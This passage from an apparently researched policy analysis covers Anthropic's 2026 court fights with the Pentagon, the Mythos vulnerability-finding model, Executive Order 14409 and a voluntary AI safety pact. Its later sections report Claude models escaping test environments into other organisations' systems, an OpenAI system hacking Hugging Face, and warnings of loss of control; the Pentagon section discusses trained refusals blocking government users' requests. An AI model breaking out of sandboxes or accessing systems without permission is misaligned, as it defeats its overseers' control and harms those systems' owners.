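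### Two laws and two courts

As Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief, Hegseth designated the company under two statutes, so it filed two cases on 9 March. Challenges under the 2018 statute go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic brought its other claims before Judge Lin in San Francisco.

| | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
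| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's ban, Hegseth's order to contractors, and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked all three actions for the time being | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
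| Main ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the government, by two judges to one |
| Retaliation for speech | Found | Rejected |

The second row of the table explains part of the disagreement. Both statutes concern sabotage and similar interference, but Judge Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an "adversary". She held that the law was aimed at covert attacks and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. A contributor to Lawfare, a legal publication, made the same argument from the law's history, noting that Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into classified Pentagon networks.

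The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product to disrupt its use. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding such a risk. Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, partly by teaching it to follow a "constitution", a written set of principles. He wrote that these restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The argument over the overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

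This is a better argument than the one about remote shutdown. The Pentagon can read and renegotiate a contract, but it cannot inspect a model's training in the same way, so a soldier may discover a refusal only when it happens. Safety advocates want developers to train models to refuse some requests, which makes the product less predictable for a military customer.

But the argument also applies to other leading developers, which train their models to refuse some requests too. The government's main example to Judge Lin came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts in 2025. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the agency suspected malice. The Pentagon instead used Claude Gov, a version built for national security work, which it could test on the tasks it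 had in mind.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington because she thought the statute did not authorise the exclusion. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticised the majority for using a dictionary to interpret key parts of the statute when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat.

Both statutes also require the secretary to determine that milder measures are not reasonably available. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, told the appeals judges in May that the government could simply stop buying Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). In the California case, the government argued that this would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, since another company might build Claude into something it sold to the Pentagon. That is a real gap in Dunbar's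 argument, but Judge Lin noted that Michael's memo had not mentioned it, that ordinary procurement rules already cover risky subcontractors, and that Hegseth had not described to Congress any alternative he had considered.

The courts also disagreed about whether the government's process was fair. Judge Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the ban, because it could have corrected the mistake about remote access. The D.C. Circuit thought it was enough that the Pentagon promptly told Anthropic its reasons and let it contest the exclusion afterwards.

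### Whether the Pentagon retaliated for speech

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for protected speech. Both courts accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety and that the Pentagon's action was serious enough to count as punishment, but they disagreed about what caused the action.

Katsas relied on the order of events, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, and the Pentagon had still given it a large contract. In January 2026 Amodei published a long essay calling for safeguards on AI weapons, and the Pentagon kept negotiating. It acted against Anthropic only when the talks broke down. Katsas admitted that Hegseth's post contained "pungent statements", but noted that it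 also repeated the demand for access to Claude for every lawful purpose. He concluded that the core of the dispute was contractual.

Judge Lin found that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. She noted that the company's two limits had been in force for two years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply-chain concern, and that the private emails were respectful throughout. The first mention of such a risk came after the dispute had reached the newspapers, and the ban came one day after Amodei's public statement. Trump and Hegseth had both attacked the company's ideology, and Michael had listed its conduct in the press among his reasons.

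She also held the government to a stricter test than Katsas did. Once Anthropic had shown that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's actions, she required officials to prove that they would have taken the same actions without it. They argued that a silent refusal would have created the same risk, but she did not think they had proved it.

Amodei gave his final refusal of the contract and his public criticism in the same statement, so the dates alone don't show which set off the dispute. But Hegseth had made the threat at a meeting with Amodei two days earlier and offered to drop it if Anthropic accepted one clause, which supports Katsas's view of the cause. Judge Lin inferred from a later government filing that signing would not have saved Anthropic, since officials said they would still have feared secret changes to the model. That seems unlikely, because Hegseth had offered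 to accept a signature and Michael was still trying to get one on 4 March.

Her argument about the scale of the response is much stronger. A disagreement over weapons and surveillance does not explain why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to do without Claude, why Hegseth tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that sells to the military, or why Michael thought hostile press coverage made software more dangerous. He might reply that a supplier who negotiates through the press is harder to trust, but that reasoning would let officials penalise almost any critic who sells to the government, because it treats criticism as evidence of untrustworthiness and untrustworthiness as a security risk.

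At the hearing, Judge Lin asked the government's lawyer whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president. The lawyer was reluctant to answer yes or no.

The two rulings overlap in part. The D.C. Circuit ruled only on the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude from its own supply chain, not on Trump's order to other agencies or Hegseth's order to contractors. A government has more freedom when it chooses suppliers than when it uses its power over the public, and Judge Lin thought those two orders went well beyond a customer's choice. The Pentagon may have dropped Claude over a contract, and Trump and Hegseth may then have gone further because they resented the company. But the rulings conflict over the Pentagon's own motives, because Judge Lin found that the designation was also retaliatory.

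Criticism of the government's conduct came from the right as well as the left. *Anthropic's Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims* (Calvert, 2026), written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, describes the harm officials do when they make flimsy security allegations and attack businesses on social media. An article in Just Security argued that courts should defer to the Pentagon if it decides that Claude is unsuitable for sensitive military work, but have less reason to defer if security is a pretext for punishing a critic.

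### Where the cases stand

Anthropic remains excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain under the 2018 law. Judge Lin's decision protects the company from the other designation, from Hegseth's order to contractors and from agencies carrying out Trump's ban. But she rejected the argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also ruled on one claim for several agencies, including NASA and the Commerce Department, because there was too little evidence that they had made a final decision. She said the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes, so neither ruling obliges it to buy Claude.

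Either result could still change. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against the August ruling. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case decided by a three-judge panel, and the case was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that the panel's decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

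The ban's cost to Anthropic is hard to measure because Judge Lin blocked most of it within a month. In that time, more than a hundred business customers contacted the company with worries about the designation. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The company had a stake in that estimate as a party to the litigation, but the government did not offer a competing one. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion. The court gave the financial harm little weight, calling it a "relatively contained risk" to one company, compared with having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

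### The June restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers to send Anthropic a letter directing it to suspend foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Under American export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even if that person is in the United States, which would explain why the letter restricted access by nationality rather than location.

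The models then went offline worldwide, although the letter was about foreign nationals. An online provider usually knows where its customers are and how they pay, but not their citizenship, so it cannot easily cut off foreigners and keep serving Americans.

Officials said they feared that foreign militaries would use the models. They acted after reports of a weakness in the models' safeguards and after Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, raised its concerns with Bessent. But the Commerce Department did not put the decision through an interagency review, in which other departments would have examined the evidence and the likely effects first.

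The need for speed is a reasonable excuse for skipping a review if a dangerous model is already in public use. But in a review, officials would have had to explain what level of risk justified the restrictions, and someone would probably have pointed out that the letter might shut the models down for Americans.

The department withdrew the restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. Anthropic said that the federal testing center had found its safeguards strong, but outsiders could not check this because the center's reports had been halted.

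In February, the Pentagon objected that Anthropic's restrictions might stop Claude from doing what the military wanted. In June, the Commerce Department had nearly the opposite concern, that the safeguards on the new models would stop too little. Safety advocates have long wanted the government to be able to halt the release of a dangerous model, and in June the administration came close to doing that. Many of them have asked for a careful regulator with roughly this power, so their grievance is mainly about the lack of a published standard and an orderly process.

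### Three explanations

If this was an ordinary dispute over procurement and security, the government should have made the same demands of every supplier, used measures in proportion to the risk, and kept using Anthropic's models where the terms suited it. The first prediction holds, given Hegseth's January memo. The third also holds, since White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos in April and, according to news reports cited by Judge Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it. The June episode fits too, because the Commerce Department acted on a specific worry and backed down within three weeks. One official gave Axios this kind of explanation for both disputes.

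The second prediction does not hold for February, because a government-wide ban went far beyond a disagreement about two military uses. The use of Mythos is also ambiguous evidence. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, used the model while the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law was still in force. It would be strange to bring a new model into one of the country's most sensitive agencies while sincerely believing that its maker might sabotage it. A practical government might accept the risk because it needed Mythos to find software flaws, but that would suggest it had never thought the risk very great.

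If commercial or personal rivalry explained the measures, one would expect competitors to have pressed for them and gained from them. OpenAI did gain, announcing a Pentagon deal hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In a memo to staff that The Information later published, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater", and accused them of "straight up lies". He told staff that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its red lines. These are allegations by the head of a competing company. OpenAI's deal may not indicate rivalry either, since a customer that drops one supplier normally signs with another.

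The wider industry did not treat Anthropic's trouble as a competitive opportunity. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities. So did TechNet and three other technology trade associations, which feared similar treatment of their members. The only outside brief supporting the government came from Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute. In June, the warning about Anthropic's model came from Amazon, which had a financial stake in the company's success.

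Personal dislike is a more plausible motive than commercial rivalry. Amodei's support for Kamala Harris and Anthropic's quarrel with David Sacks had already strained relations with the White House. But Amodei's politics were public when the Pentagon signed the $200 million agreement. Dislike of the company may have made officials harsher once the contract talks failed, but neither court found that a private grudge or a competitor's influence had caused the designation.

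If the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech, it should have attacked the company's opinions, punished it more than the contract dispute required, and treated other outspoken critics similarly. The first two predictions fit the events of February well. The two posts, the mention of the press in Michael's memo, and the breadth of the ban all point to a desire to punish the company for defying the administration in public.

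The third prediction fits the evidence less well. Trump dismissed warnings from the heads of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, but there is no sign that he ordered agencies to stop using their companies' products. Anthropic had warned about catastrophic risks for years before it lost any government business, so warnings about AI were evidently not enough to bring a penalty. By 27 February, Anthropic had also refused the Pentagon's terms and criticised them in public, and officials reacted to both.

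The contract best explains why the Pentagon dispute began, and anger at Anthropic's public stance best explains why it went so far. The June restrictions look much more like a hurried response to a security worry. Comparing Anthropic with another lab could change this judgement. If a developer had quietly refused "all lawful uses" and kept its other federal business, that would strongly suggest that the government punished Anthropic mainly for objecting publicly. But Hegseth said no other vendor had raised Anthropic's concerns, so the nearest comparison is OpenAI. If OpenAI's "safety layer" binds the Pentagon to the same two limits Anthropic wanted, the government's explanation becomes much weaker. If it consists of technical checks the Pentagon can override, Hegseth did treat the two companies alike on the point he cared about.

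## White House policy after Anthropic's Mythos model

On 7 April 2026, while its lawsuits against the Pentagon were under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company decided not to offer it to the public. The model drew the attention of the rest of the government. Eight weeks later, Trump signed an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before release, and in September he signed a safety pact with six companies. Whether these measures reversed the sidelining of safety advocates depends on who brought them about and how much they require.

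### What Mythos could do

Every large program contains mistakes, and some of them are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider make the program do something its owner does not want. Security researchers call a vulnerability a zero-day if the program's developer does not yet know about it and so has had no days to fix it. Finding zero-days in well-guarded software used to take rare skill and a lot of time, which protected the software's users.

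In *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious zero-days in a few weeks, nearly all without human guidance. They included some in every major operating system and web browser. One 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of a machine.

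A third example shows why older methods had missed so much. FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video, had contained a faulty line of code for 16 years. Automated testing tools had run that line five million times without detecting the fault. Such tools typically feed a program varied inputs and watch for failures, so they can miss a fault that only an unusual input triggers. A model that can read code may be able to work out that input.

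Anthropic chose these examples, and it benefits when customers think its product is uniquely powerful. But the maintainers of all three programs have since fixed the flaws, and the federal testing center later found that Mythos Preview was much better than the other models tested at turning known browser flaws into attacks.

Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models before long, so it gave Mythos first to companies such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It wanted them to repair their systems before attackers could use such models. The head start is useful only if these organisations work quickly, because they have to find and fix flaws across all their software, while an attacker may need only one that they missed.

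### Why the Treasury was alarmed

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. They wanted to make sure the banks knew about Mythos and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026).

A bank can usually survive a theft or a day without its computers. But banks share much of their software, so an attacker who knew of one undiscovered flaw could hit many at once, and banks in trouble could then not count on help from the others. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos had also found a way for a hacker's website to read a visitor's data from another site, such as their bank's.

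People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence showed the concern was about the financial system as a whole and was unrelated to the administration's earlier clashes with Anthropic. Other countries' reactions support this. The Bank of Canada, which had no quarrel with Anthropic, met with Canadian banks about Mythos that Friday.

Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said on Fox News that Anthropic had agreed to hold back the model "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic described the decision as its own and said it needed better safeguards before it could release models of this kind widely. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*, a legal commentary, also attributes the decision to the company. On either account, the country's protection depended on Anthropic's willingness to wait.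 Another developer might have put the same model on sale, and officials could have learned of it only when the public did.

### The draft order and the 90 days

By May the White House was considering oversight of frontier models before their release. Basu called Mythos the first serious challenge to the policy that David Sacks had helped design.

Officials shared a draft order with companies late on 19 May. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), the draft called on developers to submit certain frontier models to the government at least 90 days before release. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) described the planned framework as voluntary. Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) reported that the White House had invited leading AI executives to the signing on 21 May.

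Trump postponed the AI executive order hours before the planned signing. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. Sacks, by then outside the White House, had called him that day to object. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as the other leaders of the campaign against the order. They found allies among staff at Hassett's own National Economic Council and in Vice President Vance's office, according to Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*.

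Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes one person familiar with the discussions as saying that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted". "Doomer" is an insult for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. It poorly describes Bessent, Powell and Hassett, who had raised the alarm in April. But the remark suggests that AI safety advocates had so little standing that an opponent could discredit a cybersecurity measure by associating it with them.

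Anthropic and OpenAI supported voluntary vetting, while Musk and Zuckerberg, who run competing AI developers, did not. Sacks had accused Anthropic the year before of using safety rules to hold back its rivals. This order does not fit that accusation well, because it would have applied to models with advanced hacking abilities. The leading developers would have been the first to face a review, and slower rivals might have avoided one for a while. A long review would burden small companies more than large ones, but few small companies train models of this kind.

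Sacks's objection that a 90-day review would help China had some merit. If the American lead in hacking ability was about four months, as the federal testing center found that summer, three quarters of that time would have passed before the public could buy the new model. But a developer can keep training its next model while officials examine the last one, and Chinese companies can't copy the answers of a model they can't use. A long review reduces the developer's sales, and it delays American customers much more than it slows American research.

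### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed the order in private on 2 June, twelve days after the cancelled ceremony. The final order gave the government up to 30 days with a model. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, says some in the industry had wanted 14 days. The final limit was much closer to their request than to the limit in the draft.

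BGR found only one other notable change. The draft had agencies consult the director of NIST, while the signed order has them consult the secretary of commerce "through" that director. This gave the secretary, Howard Lutnick, a formal say. It is unclear who asked for the change, and it did not help CAISI, the testing center within NIST, which the order does not mention.

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review in four steps:

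1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyber attacks.
2. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to "other trusted partners".
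4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that companies running critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

The order's process closely resembles what Anthropic had done with Mythos, except that the government gets access first. The 30 days come before the release to partners. The public release could come later, but the order sets no minimum time between the two. The order also gives officials some influence over who gets early access, which may worry a company on bad terms with the White House.

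No developer has to take part. Trump wrote that nothing in this section of the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* describes the government's access as an "early look" at certain powerful models. The order gives testers no power to delay a release, but the government has other powers. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against two of Anthropic's models.

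The order's binding provisions apply only to federal agencies. Agencies had 30 days to prioritise defending their own networks, and CISA was to issue directives that civilian agencies must follow. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, though company participation was again voluntary. The government's personnel office was to hire more cybersecurity specialists through the Tech Force programme, which had taken on ten people in total by June, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

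The order's biggest limit is that the NSA judges models by their hacking ability alone, which was only one of the three criteria for a dangerous model in Biden's order. It would not cover a model that could help an amateur make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) judged that AI safety "isn't the centerpiece" of the policy, which is fair, though many safety advocates had warned about cyberattacks too.

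Lawyers mostly agreed on what the order said but differed over its importance. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before deployment. That slightly overstates the order's novelty, since the AI Action Plan had recommended such tests a year earlier and CAISI had continued the agreements that allowed them. But in this order the president set deadlines and assigned the work to powerful agencies.

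Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance who now works at BGR, thought Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway". Lennett also found the two versions nearly identical. Sacks did fail to stop the order, but the length of the review was its main effect on developers, and he and his allies got that cut by two thirds.

Cooksey also explained that companies fight over a voluntary measure because they fear it will become mandatory. This could happen without a new law. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* warned that the framework might become a "standard of care", the level of caution that a court expects from a responsible company. If most developers give the government 30 days and one does not, and a criminal then uses that developer's model to attack a hospital, the hospital's lawyers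 would ask why the developer skipped a precaution that its competitors took. Liability law, which Sacks and Vance both prefer to regulation, may eventually give this order some force against developers.

The agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, but the White House kept the result secret, so outsiders do not know what the precaution was. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, had warned in June of a gap between the administration's policy and its ability to carry it out. He blamed a "talent exodus" and the risk that Trump would change his mind again.

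A national security memo from the same period received less attention. According to Axios, it gave officials until October to create a programme in which frontier developers and security agencies share threat intelligence and test models together. It also required officials to develop standard methods for testing the AI systems that these agencies use. The Pentagon had three months to update its policy on autonomous weapons, one of the two subjects of its dispute with Anthropic. These instructions bind agencies, not companies, and outsiders will struggle to check compliance because much of the work is secret.

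### Coxon's warning and the "hoax" remark

The June order dealt with people who misuse AI. During the summer, developers disclosed that their own systems had misbehaved. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) recounts that Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got onto the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta also disclosed incidents in which models had reached beyond their tests.

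In early September Jacob Coxon, a little-known researcher at Anthropic, resigned and called for a pause in development to keep "superhuman" systems from escaping control. His warnings spread quickly in Washington, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI then also called for a slower pace. Sacks and his co-hosts spent much of the next episode of *All-In* describing the reaction as an organised "doomer" campaign.

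Others suspected a commercial motive. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) reported that some critics thought the chief executives were trying to impress investors. Warning that a product is dangerously powerful can advertise it, but it can also frighten buyers, and Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Neither suspicion explains much about Coxon, who gave up a job at the company before giving the warning.

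Trump responded on 14 September, when he phoned Jensen Huang on stage at the *All-In* Summit and told a cheering audience that fears of an AI catastrophe were a "hoax". This went further than Sacks's complaint about panic because it implied deliberate deception. Trump later told voters not to "kill the Golden Goose", an expression he has used for both AI and data centers. He evidently saw the warnings as a threat to an industry on which he had staked much of his economic record.

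At the United Nations the following week, he still wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold contrasted this position even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

### The luncheon and the pact

Fifteen days after the "hoax" remark, Trump held a luncheon on AI at the White House. Dario Amodei attended, seven months after Trump had told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Trump and Amodei signed the resulting agreement, along with Huang, Musk, Zuckerberg, Sundar Pichai of Google and Greg Brockman of OpenAI.

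The agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is 308 words long. It asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
- **Internal checks.** A team within the company confirms that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
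- **Outside audits.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- **Board oversight.** An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

On paper, the pact goes beyond the June order. It covers biological and chemical weapons and uses the safety advocates' term "alignment". Its passage on unintended hacking addresses a form of loss of control, a danger the AI Action Plan had not discussed directly. It also includes independent audits, which the signatories of that month's letter to the Senate had requested.

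But the letter asked for mandatory audits, and nobody enforces the pact, which Trump called "morally binding". TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks it, and noted that companies can apparently choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private. Trump also mentioned a board to oversee the safety of AI tools, but did not say who would sit on it. He may have meant the committees that each company is to set up.

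Banks manage risk in a similar way, with internal controls, separate teams to check them, auditors and a board. But banks also have government examiners, who can demand their records and order them to change. The pact has the same internal layers but no government examiners. Trump seemed to doubt that examiners would help, telling reporters that it is "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models" because they are so complex. He said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch people who misused AI. But there is no criminal to catch when a model breaks into a system without anyone asking it to.

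Events at OpenAI show why the missing examiner matters. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* cites a *New York Times* report that staff raised security concerns months before an OpenAI system hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that the concerns went unheeded. Nine days after the luncheon, three researchers said that OpenAI had fired them, and wrote that "fear and unclear rules stymie AI safety work". OpenAI may have had other reasons for dismissing them. But two of the pact's four layers consist of employees, who can protect the public only if they can report bad news without losing their jobs.

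The pact is also not clearly stronger than the promises companies made under Biden. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to hold back any model whose risks they could not keep within limits. The 2026 pact calls for companies to fix the problems they find, but none of its four layers requires them to hold back a model until they do. Its advantage is that it specifies who inside and outside the company should check the work.

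In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called the commitment in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, though one that left questions open. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that it was "no substitute for hard law". He said that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. If so, a three-month audit may describe a model the company has already replaced.

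Zuckerberg called the pact a start, and its text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. There was little sign of that happening soon, as Trump still opposed federal legislation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said consensus was "elusive" and that technical change had made an earlier House report on AI obsolete.

### "Super Intelligence" and the task force

On the day of the luncheon, Trump also ordered the executive branch to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". He had complained since July 2025 that the word "artificial" was unfair to the technology, and had asked his followers to vote on alternatives such as "Supreme Intelligence", according to Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). The order presents the new term as a better description of the technology's "promise, potential,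 and rapidly advancing capabilities", not as a warning.

The order binds federal officials, and they have taken it seriously. In November, during a nationwide halt to air traffic, a reporter asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin whether AI might be the cause. "We call it 'SI' around here," Mullin replied, possibly as a joke. The change is awkward for safety advocates because officials who want to write about superintelligence in the advocates' sense now need another word for it.

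Five days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Fortune also lists Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, government personnel chief Scott Kupor and the Pentagon's Emil Michael as members. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) adds Vance and Bessent. None of them is known mainly for work on AI safety. Michael had written the memo that called Anthropic an unacceptable risk, so the company now faces one of its main opponents on the task force as well as at the Pentagon.

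Trump told the group to coordinate federal work so that America keeps its lead and the technology benefits Americans. He did not say what powers it would have, as The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) pointed out. The group has since told developers to report incidents, but its powers are unknown, so it is hard to tell what would happen to a company that refused.

By early November the White House had formally established the task force, and Trump had commissioned a report on AI risks from PCAST, according to ABC News. The report could be very influential if the council took the risks seriously, because most of its members are technology executives, whom Trump could hardly dismiss as opponents of the industry. However, neither Trump nor the companies have to follow the council's advice.

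Trump's remarks became milder that month. According to Reuters, he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the US far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Accepting guardrails is compatible with opposing regulation if companies build the guardrails themselves, which is also the best description of the September pact. That approach leaves little room for the binding rules that most safety advocates want. Still, Trump had earlier called the danger a hoax, so his talk of managing bad elements was some change in his position.

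The table sets out what each of these measures requires.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Who checks compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence under Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | CISA, for civilian agencies |
| Government access to models before release | No one | No one; the NSA only decides which models qualify |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities | No one in law | Company staff, auditors the companies choose, and company boards |
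| "Super Intelligence" order | The executive branch | Officials themselves |
| Super Intelligence Force | Unclear | It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff |
| PCAST report on AI risks | No one | No one |

### Who brought the concerns back

These events may mean that the advocates regained some influence, or that security and finance officials took up some of the advocates' concerns for their own reasons, without listening to the advocates any more than before.

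Events that spring mostly support the idea that officials acted for their own reasons. Bessent and Powell worried about banks, and the order that followed put the Treasury and two security agencies in charge of a framework limited to cyber attacks. If safety researchers had shaped the framework, it would probably have covered at least biological weapons and given some role to the testing center where their colleagues had worked. It did neither, and an opponent used "doomers" as a reason to drop it entirely.

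Anthropic complicates this account. The lab, which is associated with AI safety, built Mythos, decided to withhold it and discussed its abilities with officials. The June order then adopted something close to Anthropic's plan for a staged release. The company's arguments had not persuaded the White House that AI was dangerous, but a model that could break into ordinary software was much more convincing. Mythos gave Anthropic real influence that independent safety groups cannot gain in the same way, because they have no such model to show.

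The advocates have a better claim to influence over events in the autumn. Coxon's resignation, the incidents at AI companies and the chief executives' calls for a slower pace helped bring loss of control to the centre of national debate. Within a month, Trump had signed a document that mentioned alignment and independent audits. He probably would not have done so without that debate. However, the other people known to have negotiated or signed it were company heads, most of whom had an interest in keeping it voluntary. The advocates helped put the issue before Trump, but the industry and its allies in government had far more say in his response.

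The White House only partly reversed its sidelining of AI safety advocates in 2026. It treated hackers' misuse of AI as a government problem but left loss of control mainly to the companies. Amodei was again a guest of the president, but there is no public sign that any independent safety organisation got a comparable hearing. The task force's promised consultations with public interest groups will be a fair test of whether that has changed, especially if officials publish what the groups tell them and explain what they did about it.

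## Whether the dispute follows party lines

Trump and David Sacks have treated Anthropic as a political opponent, and a reasonable case can be made for that view. Safety advocates got federal posts under Biden, Dario Amodei supported Kamala Harris, and Reid Hoffman, who defended Anthropic against Sacks, has invested in the company and opposes Trump. If AI safety is a Democratic project, then Trump did only what new presidents normally do when he replaced the other party's appointees with his own.

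The charge is partly right about individuals, but anyone who wanted to test AI models for the government in 2024 had to do it under Biden, and Collin Burns was willing to do a similar job under Trump. The politics of a few company leaders and investors are also weak evidence of which legislators and voters want rules for AI. Republicans' response when the White House asked them to stop states from writing such rules is better evidence.

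### The moratorium and the 99–1 vote

In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of Trump's tax and budget bill. The Senate can pass such a bill by a simple majority, but its provisions have to concern taxes or spending, so the Senate Commerce Committee tied the moratorium to $500 million of new broadband money, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Sacks and Michael Kratsios supported the moratorium, and it was the top priority for companies including Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

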